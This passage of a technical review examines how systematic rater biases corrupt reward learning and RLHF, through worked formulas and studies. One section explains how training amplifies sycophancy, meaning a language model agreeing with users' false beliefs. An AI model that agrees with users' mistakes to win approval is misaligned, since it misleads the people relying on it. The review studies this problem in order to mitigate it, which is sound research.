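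Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, after reversing some of the labels at random. If a share s of labels is reversed, an answer that raters prefer with probability p wins with probability

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If 30% of labels are reversed, an answer that would otherwise win 75% of comparisons wins only 60%. Its log-odds of winning fall from 1.10 to 0.41, but it still wins more often than it loses.

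The reward models roughly followed this pattern. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The formula gives 23% for an answer with a 75% win rate. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

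Reversing half of the labels makes them no more informative than coin tosses. Wu used a reward model trained on such data to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The picks were therefore no better than random ones, but the scores the model gave them kept rising as the number of answers increased.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest difference in reward, the small model disagreed with the clean-label model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu reversed the same number at random. Reversing every label in a group is a systematic error, even if it affects only close calls. But real raters may not err this way. Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to overturn comes from language models acting as judges, and the people in the repeat test changed only some of their slight preferences.

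### How a small shared lean grows in training

Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong habit in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The process has three steps:

1. Raters compare an answer that agrees with the user's mistake with one that corrects it. Suppose that accuracy gives the correction an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, but that raters also like supportive answers, which adds a push of 0.7 towards agreement. Agreement is then ahead by 0.2, so raters pick it 55% of the time.
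2. The reward model learns to give agreement 0.2 more reward. Hiring more raters does not remove a shared push.
3. Developers train the language model to earn more reward, which makes high-scoring answers more common.

In an idealised version of the last step, the new probability of each answer y is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) exp(t r(y))

Here t measures how hard training pushes towards reward. The odds of agreement are multiplied by exp(0.2t). If the model agreed with the mistake 30% of the time before training, the results are:

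| Training pressure, t | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters were almost evenly split, but the model ends up agreeing nearly every time. Without the push, the correction would have led by 0.5, and at t = 10 the model would have agreed only 0.3% of the time.

This growth requires the original model to sometimes agree with a particular mistake and sometimes correct it, because training can't favour agreeing answers if the model never gives them. Agreeing answers must also earn more reward than corrections. When training pressure is weak, the average reward of each kind of answer determines whether agreement rises or falls, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

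Weak training pressure can reduce sycophancy even when raters pick agreement more often than not. Suppose that nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and a tenth, outrageous one beats it 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons on average. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average over all ten is −0.09. If the original model produces all ten equally often, the correction earns more reward than the average agreeing answer, and weak training pressure shifts the model towards correcting.

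The paper's test of the link between reward and behaviour used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

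These experiments measured which answers reward models score higher, and a reward model could score agreement higher even if raters did not prefer it. Earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people do tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. The reason is less clear, but raters may find agreement kinder or share the user's misconception. If they share it, the bias should be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers this as a conjecture and does not test it.

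### Distress, fatigue and order

Some raters' work involves reading about abuse, violence and suicide for long periods. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the strain could create another shared bias by making these raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

This is an untested hypothesis. As an illustration, they suppose that 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and that strain raises the chance of picking the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of ratings favouring that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and the inferred difference in reward rises from 0 to 0.12. In the idealised training above, with t = 10, that difference would raise the share of comforting answers from 30% to 59%. But nobody has measured how many ratings come from strained raters or how much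 strain affects their choices.

Raters who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't increase the bias, but a designer who ignores it will be too confident in the result.

The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove disturbing material from websites, rather than from people who compare AI answers. The most direct test would track whether individual raters' preferences change as they read more distressing material, but it would need records that AI companies hold. Outsiders could test whether models are especially comforting in conversations about distress. But a company might have designed its model that way, so this would not show that strained raters were the cause.

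Some evidence suggests that ratings change during long projects. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. Over seven batches, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which might mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Working faster did not predict disagreement.

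Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the fall in agreement. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, and the students labelled the same tweets days or weeks apart. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The higher figure might mean that the students were working together, although the software hid their labels from one another. The fall in agreement also doesn't show whether the errors were mostly in one direction.

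Changes between days may matter as much as changes within a session. For one of the two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the share of recent passages labelled "annoying" rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

The texts a rater has just read can also affect the next rating. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but experiments on rating emotion and hate speech have found similar effects. Showing each rater the texts in a different random order turns most of this bias into random error.

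Randomising the order of the two answers keeps a rater's bias towards one position from reversing the inferred preference, because the bias favours each answer about equally often. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time when the order was random, although individual raters may still have favoured one position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time, so replacing human raters with a model can introduce a bias that the humans lacked as a group.

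None of these studies shows whether tiredness changes which AI answers people prefer. A test like the one on the Swedish nurses could check this by randomly assigning the same pairs of answers to raters at the start or end of their shifts.

### Expert graders

Companies can hire experts when ordinary raters lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

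How often expert raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored AI answers agreed 77% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 88% of the time on a set from an emergency department. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 emotional-support answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on how soothing the answers were but only 0.40 on how far the answers endorsed the user, the quality that matters most for sycophancy.

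Few of the HealthBench physicians were consistently strict or lenient, and such differences explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. They disagreed most about borderline answers, as the noisy-rational model predicts. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Including those facts might therefore improve agreement more than hiring different physicians. As with the radiologists, comparing the physicians with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share.

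Experts can also disagree systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. Only 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention disorders.

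The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer was clear about the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist gave a 4, this one gave 163 a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that an answer needed to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

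Differences in raters' standards matter in RLHF, but a constant difference in strictness would not, because it cancels when each rater compares two answers. If one answer includes a disclaimer and the other a better referral, these two psychiatrists might disagree every time. Averaging their ratings produces a 3, which neither of them thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues chose three people with different backgrounds, so the study shows that such conflicts occur but not how common they are among psychiatrists.

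Hiring experts should remove some systematic errors, since a doctor is less likely to share a patient's misconception. But experts' ratings also reflect the customs of their profession. If the American cardiologists who favoured defibrillators against the guidelines graded AI answers, the reward model would probably learn to favour defibrillators too. Selecting raters for agreement could make this worse. For example, if a company hired only psychiatrists who insist on disclaimers, its model would learn that standard as if the whole profession held it.

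### Doctors who override AI advice

Experts also reveal their preferences when they reject a machine's advice at work. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training medical AI on these overrides. In earlier studies, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of automated medication alerts, so there would be plenty of data. Unlike most RLHF comparisons, these choices have consequences that the system can later observe.

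An override does not always mean that the advice was bad. Suppose the system suggests a particular drug for heart failure. An experienced doctor may reject it because the patient's potassium is too high, whereas a new nurse practitioner may refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never prescribed the drug. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons, each of which calls for a different response:

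| Reason for the override | What the system should change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that is not in the record | The patient information it uses |
| The clinician disagrees on the same information | The reward function |
| The clinician lacks time or staff | Nothing |
| The clinic has its own rule | Its account of local rules |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

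A system that treats every override as disagreement can learn to withhold good advice. In an example from Singh and colleagues, 70% of clinicians reject the right drug because they lack the skill to prescribe it, and the system infers that referral is better. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues would give less weight to less skilled clinicians by assigning them a lower β.

Clinicians rarely state why they overrode the advice, so the system has to infer the reason. It also has to infer their skill, partly from how well its current reward function predicts their choices. A doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong could therefore look unskilled. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose to check the learned reward against patients' outcomes. They developed the proposal while working on a system already in use but have not yet published a test of its predictions.

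Singh and colleagues also warn that giving skilled doctors more weight reinforces any habits those doctors share. If the doctors in one organisation refer too few patients to cardiologists, the system will learn to recommend fewer referrals. Doctors cannot override advice they never receive, so the system loses the data that might correct the mistake. They suggest occasionally testing recommendations that the system has stopped making, and comparing its recommendations with guidelines and with practice at other hospitals. Patients' outcomes can also help, but only with careful causal analysis, because referred patients may have been sicker to begin with.

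## Adjusting for how reliable each expert or answer is

Singh and colleagues propose giving less skilled clinicians a lower β. This is the simplest way to deal with human error because it keeps the noisy-rational formula and changes only how much weight the learner gives each choice. A designer can set β for a whole dataset, for each type of feedback, for each expert or for each answer. Adjusting β helps against systematic error only if good choices end up with a higher β than bad ones.

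### What changing β can do

The expert in the worked example prefers A by 0.5 but picks B 62% of the time because of a push of −1. The log-odds of choosing A are −0.5, and the learner divides them by whatever β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Inferred difference, A minus B |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −5 |

For any positive β, the inferred reward is higher for B than for A. Lowering β, which means trusting the expert less, makes the error larger, because an unreliable expert would favour B so clearly only if the difference in reward were big. Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong β does not change which option ranks higher. Correcting β therefore cannot repair a preference that a bias has reversed.

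Using different values of β for different choices can reverse the sign. Suppose that n_A choices favour A and the learner gives each of them a rationality parameter of β_A, while n_B choices favour B with β_B. The best-fitting reward puts A ahead exactly when

n_A β_A > n_B β_B

This is because, when the estimated difference starts at zero, each choice moves it towards the chosen option in proportion to that choice's β, like a vote with weight β. Out of 100 choices, this expert makes 38 for A and 62 for B, so A wins if β_B is less than 61% of β_A. Lowering β for every choice, or for choices picked at random, leaves B ahead.

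### Measuring β for each type of feedback

People may be more reliable when they compare two routes than when they steer a robot along one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues therefore measured β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave simulated people four known rewards to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback for each, and found the β that best explained the feedback. The learner then used this β and five more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward, which consisted of the values of four tile colours on a grid.

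When the simulated people really were noisy-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. The fitted β did much better than the usual default of 1 when people were very erratic.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to A being better by 1 and B being better by 1. A is better, but the person picks B by mistake. If the learner assumes β is 1, it still assigns a 27% probability to A being better. If it assumes β is 10, that probability falls below 1 in 20,000. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

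They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, though it often did much worse than a learner that knew the correct model of the bias. It did not help when people were too optimistic about what would happen. In a test that combined short-sightedness with attention to extremes, the default β lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, the fitted β lost 11%, and the correct model lost 5%. The standard errors were around 10 points, so the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance.

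These gains are consistent with the limit on a single β. With only five pieces of feedback, the learner's estimate depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and a low β stops it from drawing strong conclusions from a few biased choices. This benefit should shrink as the learner gets more feedback.

A close fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee that a learner will infer the reward accurately. For extremely short-sighted people, the noisy-rational formula matched the behaviour closely, and the fitted β hardly varied from one reward to another. The learner still did worse than one with the correct model, because many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

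Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard to give by using slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request, since β also affects which type is most informative.

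Measuring β this way requires people to pursue a reward that the researchers chose, which is easy to arrange with coloured tiles. A hospital could ask doctors to judge written cases as if a missed case were ten times as bad as a false alarm, but a doctor's β on written cases may differ from their β at the end of a night shift.

### Estimating β for each person

If many people judge the same items, a learner can estimate each person's β without knowing the reward in advance. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the rewards and each worker's β together. In their model, β ranges from −1 to 1, so the learner can ignore someone who answers at random and reverse the answers of someone who is usually wrong.

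The method raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2% on 250,249 real judgements of which of two faces was older, and from 68.0% to 69.6% on a smaller set about the difficulty of reading passages. The advantage became large when the researchers added fake workers who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. So the method is good at catching people who behave very differently from the rest, and the original datasets apparently had few of them.

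The learner cannot catch an error that most people share. Since β can be negative here, it can tell the rewards from their exact opposites only by assuming that most workers are trying to answer correctly. If most experts followed a mistaken custom on most questions, the few who resisted it would seem to be answering wrongly on purpose. The learner would give them a negative β and count their correct answers as further evidence for the custom.

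In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models. They estimate each rater's reliability from how the raters' answers fit together, and give more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. Under their formula, a comparison that splits the raters evenly counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. Giving more weight to agreement makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness. But if all the raters like flattery, they will all choose the flattering answers, and those comparisons will get the most weight.

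A richer model also gives each expert a personal bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that expert i acts on a distorted version of the true reward. For two options, this means

log-odds of A = β_i(Δ + ε_i)

where ε_i is the expert's own distortion. In their grid simulations, the method did about 30% better on average than standard IRL.

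The formula cannot separate the true difference from a distortion that everyone shares, because adding 1 to Δ and subtracting 1 from every ε_i gives the same predictions. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution, and in the more complex tasks they penalise large distortions. The penalty favours solutions in which the distortions roughly cancel out, so any shared distortion ends up in the reward. Their grid tests could not reveal this problem because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the experts' distortions from a bell curve centred on zero, whereas the distortions of doctors who share a regional custom lean the same way.

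### Lowering β for answers that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each answer. In one of their examples, a classic puzzle, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more probable, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

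A language model acts as the judge. It reads the question, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability, D_f, that the choice reflects a bias. The learner then uses

β = logistic(k(θ − D_f))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The threshold, θ, is the value of D_f at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with a D_f of 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D_f of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

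D_f depends on the answer the person chose, so someone who correctly picks "bank teller" keeps a high β even though the question makes a mistake likely. When Horter and colleagues instead based β only on how likely the question was to mislead people, the trained model gave the right answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with a constant β (9.9%). Basing β on the chosen answer raised this to 54.6%. The question-only β didn't help because the majority still wins under the voting rule when a question's right and wrong answers have the same β.

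The researchers used two datasets. One has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The other has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated all the human ratings by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

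ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged the small dataset and identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, judged the large one. It was systematically wrong about some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which ones and reverse its scores for them. After this calibration, it was right 82% of the time.

The table shows how often a model trained on the large dataset answered correctly. Before training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

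| Correct to biased ratings | β fixed at 1 | β set for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

At 1 to 3, the researchers also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a random β. All of them failed about as badly as a β of 1, as the voting rule predicts. On the small dataset, setting β for each answer gave 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the alternatives. That was 8.3 points better than before training, but with only 21 test questions the improvement was not statistically significant. Training on the large dataset did not significantly lower scores on a separate test of truthfulness.

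The method gets worse as biased ratings become more common. For a rough calculation, suppose that β is always 1 or 0 and that the judge is right about a share q of the questions for one type of bias. With three biased ratings for each correct one, the ratio of correct to biased ratings that keep their weight is q to 3(1 − q), so the judge must be right more than 75% of the time for the correct ones to outnumber the biased ones. With five biased ratings for each correct one, it must be right more than 83% of the time.

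The results for individual biases fit this calculation. The 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time each improved by over 80 percentage points. The four it judged correctly less than 55% of the time improved by 1 point at most, and the judge was less than 80% accurate on every bias that barely improved.

Horter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method is fairly insensitive to a poor judge. They added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and found that the changes in β still did more good than harm on average. But they calculated this from the values of β and did not train a model on the noisy scores. With three biased ratings for each correct one, a judge that poor would probably fail.

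### Whose standard the judge applies

The judge says which answer is more biased. When one answer is biased and the other is correct, this amounts to saying which is correct. If β is nearly 0 for every choice the judge considers biased, only the ratings that agree with the judge still count. The raters then determine only how many times each of the judge's opinions counts.

This makes it hard to tell how much, if at all, the learned reward depends on the raters. Comparing the method with a model trained directly on the judge's choices would show this, but Horter and colleagues compared it only with fixed and random values of β. Their results are good evidence that a judge can overrule bad ratings, but weaker evidence that the method recovers what people want.

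The calibration adds another outside standard, since the learner decides when to overrule the judge by using examples labelled from the datasets' answer keys. This is harmless for the question about Linda, because probability theory gives the correct answer whatever anyone values. But Horter and colleagues also list a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards among human biases. A judge that looked for this bias in patients' choices would be deciding how much patients should care about next month compared with next year.

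Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for errors of logic and probability, but it doesn't cover many of the disputed choices in medicine. For example, a judge that gives a low β to cardiologists who recommend defibrillators against the guidelines treats their choice as the result of a mistaken belief rather than unusual values.

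A better judge would recognise more biases, but its standard would still come from somewhere other than the raters. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) found that training on the choices a weak language model was most confident about worked better than training on a full set of human ratings. So even a weak model's judgement can be useful, but this doesn't show whether its standard is right where values differ.

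Some methods don't require knowing which answer is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves and to questions whose answers depend on the wording. This should remove some noise, but neither check would detect a bias that affects a rater the same way every time.

Another option is to look for ratings that don't fit the rest. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) first train a language model on all the comparisons, then give each comparison a weight and retrain. At a weight of 1 the label counts fully, at a half it is ignored, and at 0 it is reversed. Only labels that clearly conflict with the first model's predictions lose weight. When they deliberately reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels, the retrained model performed as well at the higher rates as at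 the lower ones.

This works only if the first round of training gets the general direction right. Reversing every label and replacing each w with 1 − w leaves the fit unchanged, so if most labels share an error, the method will treat the accurate ones as mistakes.

It also has trouble with close calls. Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone can tell from one label whether it has been reversed, even if they know the true preference. If reversed and normal labels are equally common and d is the true log-odds, the error rate is at least

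1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

The chance that a single label differs from the answer people would normally choose is 1% if they would choose that answer 99% of the time, and 25% if they would choose it 75% of the time. A single label is therefore least informative about close calls, which are also the easiest for a small influence to reverse.

### Discarding experts who depart from the consensus

In their intensive-care study, Bovenzi and colleagues went further and removed suspicious cases. They inferred a reward from all the patients' records, then scored each patient's treatment by how far the doctors' actions fell short of the best actions under that reward. In the main analysis, they discarded the worst-scoring half of the records and inferred a new reward from the rest.

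Bovenzi and colleagues describe the discarded treatment as suboptimal, but their evidence for this is weak. Patients whose treatment was discarded were not significantly more or less likely to die in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). The researchers reasonably reply that death is a crude measure of care. They also found that patients with the worst scores tended to end up in worse states, but they measured this with the inferred reward itself, so it is not an independent check.

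Discarding records did not always make the reward look more sensible. In one version of the low blood pressure analysis, the average heart rate in the 25 highest-reward states rose from 77 to 103 beats a minute, which is slightly above the normal range.

The method is most dangerous when the consensus is wrong. In the worked example, 38% of choices favour A, which is truly better, and the first round of inference concludes that B is better. Discarding the choices that fit this conclusion worst removes choices of A:

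| Share discarded | Remaining choices of A | Inferred difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | −0.5 |
| 20% | 22.5% | −1.24 |
| 50% | 0% | No lower limit |

If the consensus is right, discarding data exaggerates the correct preference in the same way. In both cases, the remaining data look more consistent than the original, so the designer may wrongly conclude that the method removed errors.

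Bovenzi and colleagues say their approach is particularly useful when a large proportion of experts perform poorly. That could be true if the experts make different mistakes. If most of them share a regional custom, the discarded half will include the doctors who resisted it. It may also include doctors who responded correctly to something missing from the record.

The researchers acknowledge that they assume a clear consensus about good treatment, and that errors in the first reward affect which records they discard. They suggest starting the inference from several random points and discarding only the records that score badly every time, or discarding fewer records over more rounds. This would help if the first reward was wrong by chance, but a shared custom would bias every run in the same direction.

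### Experts whose shortfall is known

Worse experts' choices can also provide information, although the methods so far treat these experts as a problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study a learner that observes one perfect expert and several imperfect ones. For each imperfect expert, the learner knows a limit, ξ, on how much less reward that expert earns than the perfect one.

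Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the perfect doctor always gives drug A. Then A is at least as good as drug B, but the difference could be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose another doctor always gives B to the same patients and loses at most 0.05 by doing so. The difference must then be between 0 and 0.05. The perfect doctor's choices alone could not have shown that B is nearly as good, which would be useful to know if the hospital ran out of A.

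An imperfect expert is most informative when they perform almost as well as the perfect one but act differently. If the perfect doctor always gives treatment A, an imperfect doctor who does the same adds no information. If the imperfect doctor instead gives B to a tenth of patients, and their average loss is at most 0.05, then A could still be better than B by up to 0.5. The learner needs more data with imperfect experts, because it has to estimate how often each one takes each action.

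Poiani and colleagues assume the limits are known. In their racing example, a team could get them from drivers' lap times, since everyone agrees that faster is better. But in medicine, measuring a doctor's shortfall requires knowing how bad each kind of error is, which is usually what the learner is trying to find out.

Outcome data and a rough idea of doctors' values could narrow down the limit on how far a doctor falls short. Of the two radiologists compared earlier, the less accurate one makes about 1 more miss and 3.2 more false alarms per 100 patients. If a miss is between 5.6 and 7.9 times as bad as a false alarm, as Chan and colleagues estimated for most radiologists, the shortfall is equivalent to between 9 and 11 false alarms per 100 patients. A hospital with good follow-up records could make this calculation. But the result is an average over all patients, whereas the theory requires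 a limit that holds in every situation, including rare ones in which a generally good doctor does badly.

Someone also has to identify the perfect expert. If a designer chooses a cardiologist who implants defibrillators out of custom, every reward the method allows will rank the defibrillator at least as high as the alternatives for the patients who receive one, even if the limits on the other doctors are accurate.

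## Models that represent the bias itself

A structured bias model is a model of choice that represents a particular systematic error, such as a false belief or short-sightedness. The learner fits the reward and the error together, which gives it an explanation of why the expert errs. Weighting or discarding choices doesn't provide this. If the model is right, even a mistake that the expert makes most of the time is evidence of what the expert wanted.

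### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, keep the exponential of the noisy-rational model but change what goes into it:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × expected value of Σ r_d / (1 + kd))

Here r_d is the reward that arrives after d steps. The expected value uses the person's own beliefs about the world, which may be false. The number k sets how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards.

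Psychologists call this kind of discounting hyperbolic, and it makes people reverse their decisions. If k is 1 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 and 3.23). On day 30, the person switches to the $100.

Evans and colleagues apply the model to someone looking for lunch. To put numbers on their example, suppose a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 and a donut store is worth 6. The store is three steps away and the cafe is two steps beyond it. With a k of 1, the cafe looks better at the start (10/6 = 1.67, against 6/4 = 1.5), so the person sets off for it. At the door of the donut store, the donuts have their full value of 6 and the cafe is still discounted to 3.3 (10/3), so the person goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone who does not foresee this switch "naive". A "sophisticated" person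 foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

The noisy-rational model treats a visit to the donut shop as evidence that the person prefers donuts. In one test, the person ate donuts in two episodes and took a longer route to the cafe in a third. A learner that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A learner that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. The researchers also showed the episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show that people reason like the model.

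False beliefs can mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose someone walks towards a noodle shop, finds it closed and settles for the cafe next door. A learner that assumes the person knew about the closure will either attribute some reward to the longer walk or treat it as a mistake. If the model includes beliefs, the learner can consider the simpler explanation that the person wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

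### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent many biases within one framework by altering the Bellman update, the standard calculation for planning several steps ahead. It works out the value of each state, V(s), which is the total reward a person can expect from there on:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

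For each action, a, the calculation goes through the states s′ that might follow. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each new state, weights the total by its probability, and keeps the best action's result. Repeating this for every state until the values stop changing gives the best plan. Each part of the formula can go wrong in its own way:

| Part of the update | Change | Bias it represents |
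|---|---|---|
| The maximum | An average weighted towards better actions | Random error, as in the noisy-rational model |
| The probabilities | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| The probabilities | Raise those of good outcomes | Optimism |
| The reward | Compress large values and give losses extra weight | Insensitivity to scale, aversion to losses |
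| The sum of present and future reward | Partly replace it with the larger of the two | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| The discount rate, γ | Lower it, or stop after a few updates | Short-sightedness |

For example, a person with an n of 2 treats a 70% chance as 84%.

The researchers simulated people with these biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the exact bias. They measured its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward, so lower is better. Every bias except the one that distorts rewards had some setting at which the learner had a lower loss than with a perfectly rational person. After 30 observed steps, a strong optimism bias gave the lowest loss.

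This can happen in a simulation where a driver has to merge into traffic and the learner has to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A far-sighted driver merges between the same two cars under all four. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who cares less about speed merges.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
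|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, the learner would have guessed 25% before watching. It learned almost nothing from the best driver because good driving looked the same whatever the driver wanted.

Random error can be informative for a similar reason. If an expert picks the better of two options 75% of the time, we can infer something about how much better it is, whereas if the expert always picked it, we could infer only that it is better.

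This does not mean that biased experts are generally better teachers. Chan, Critch and Dragan compared perfect rationality with the most informative setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse. Their learner also knew the bias exactly, whereas nobody knows a real doctor's biases that well. They suggest that people could make the bias known by deliberately acting short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, which might work in a driving simulator but hardly in intensive care.

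Wrongly assuming the noisy-rational model hurt inference far more than changing from one correctly modelled bias to another. The learner often did worse than if it had made no inference at all. For example, with 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that has seen nothing has a log loss of 4.16. If it then becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, its log loss rises to 6.9.

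An approximate model of the bias often avoided this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Modeling short-sightedness as a low discount rate also helped when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Skalse and Abate proved that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof concerns the worst case, and these simulations suggest that typical cases are milder.

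### Learning the bias from many tasks

Choosing the type of bias in advance is risky, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person turns rewards into plans, then used the network to infer rewards from new behaviour. This requires the person to plan in the same way across similar tasks. To rule out reversed values, the learner must also either know the reward in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal.

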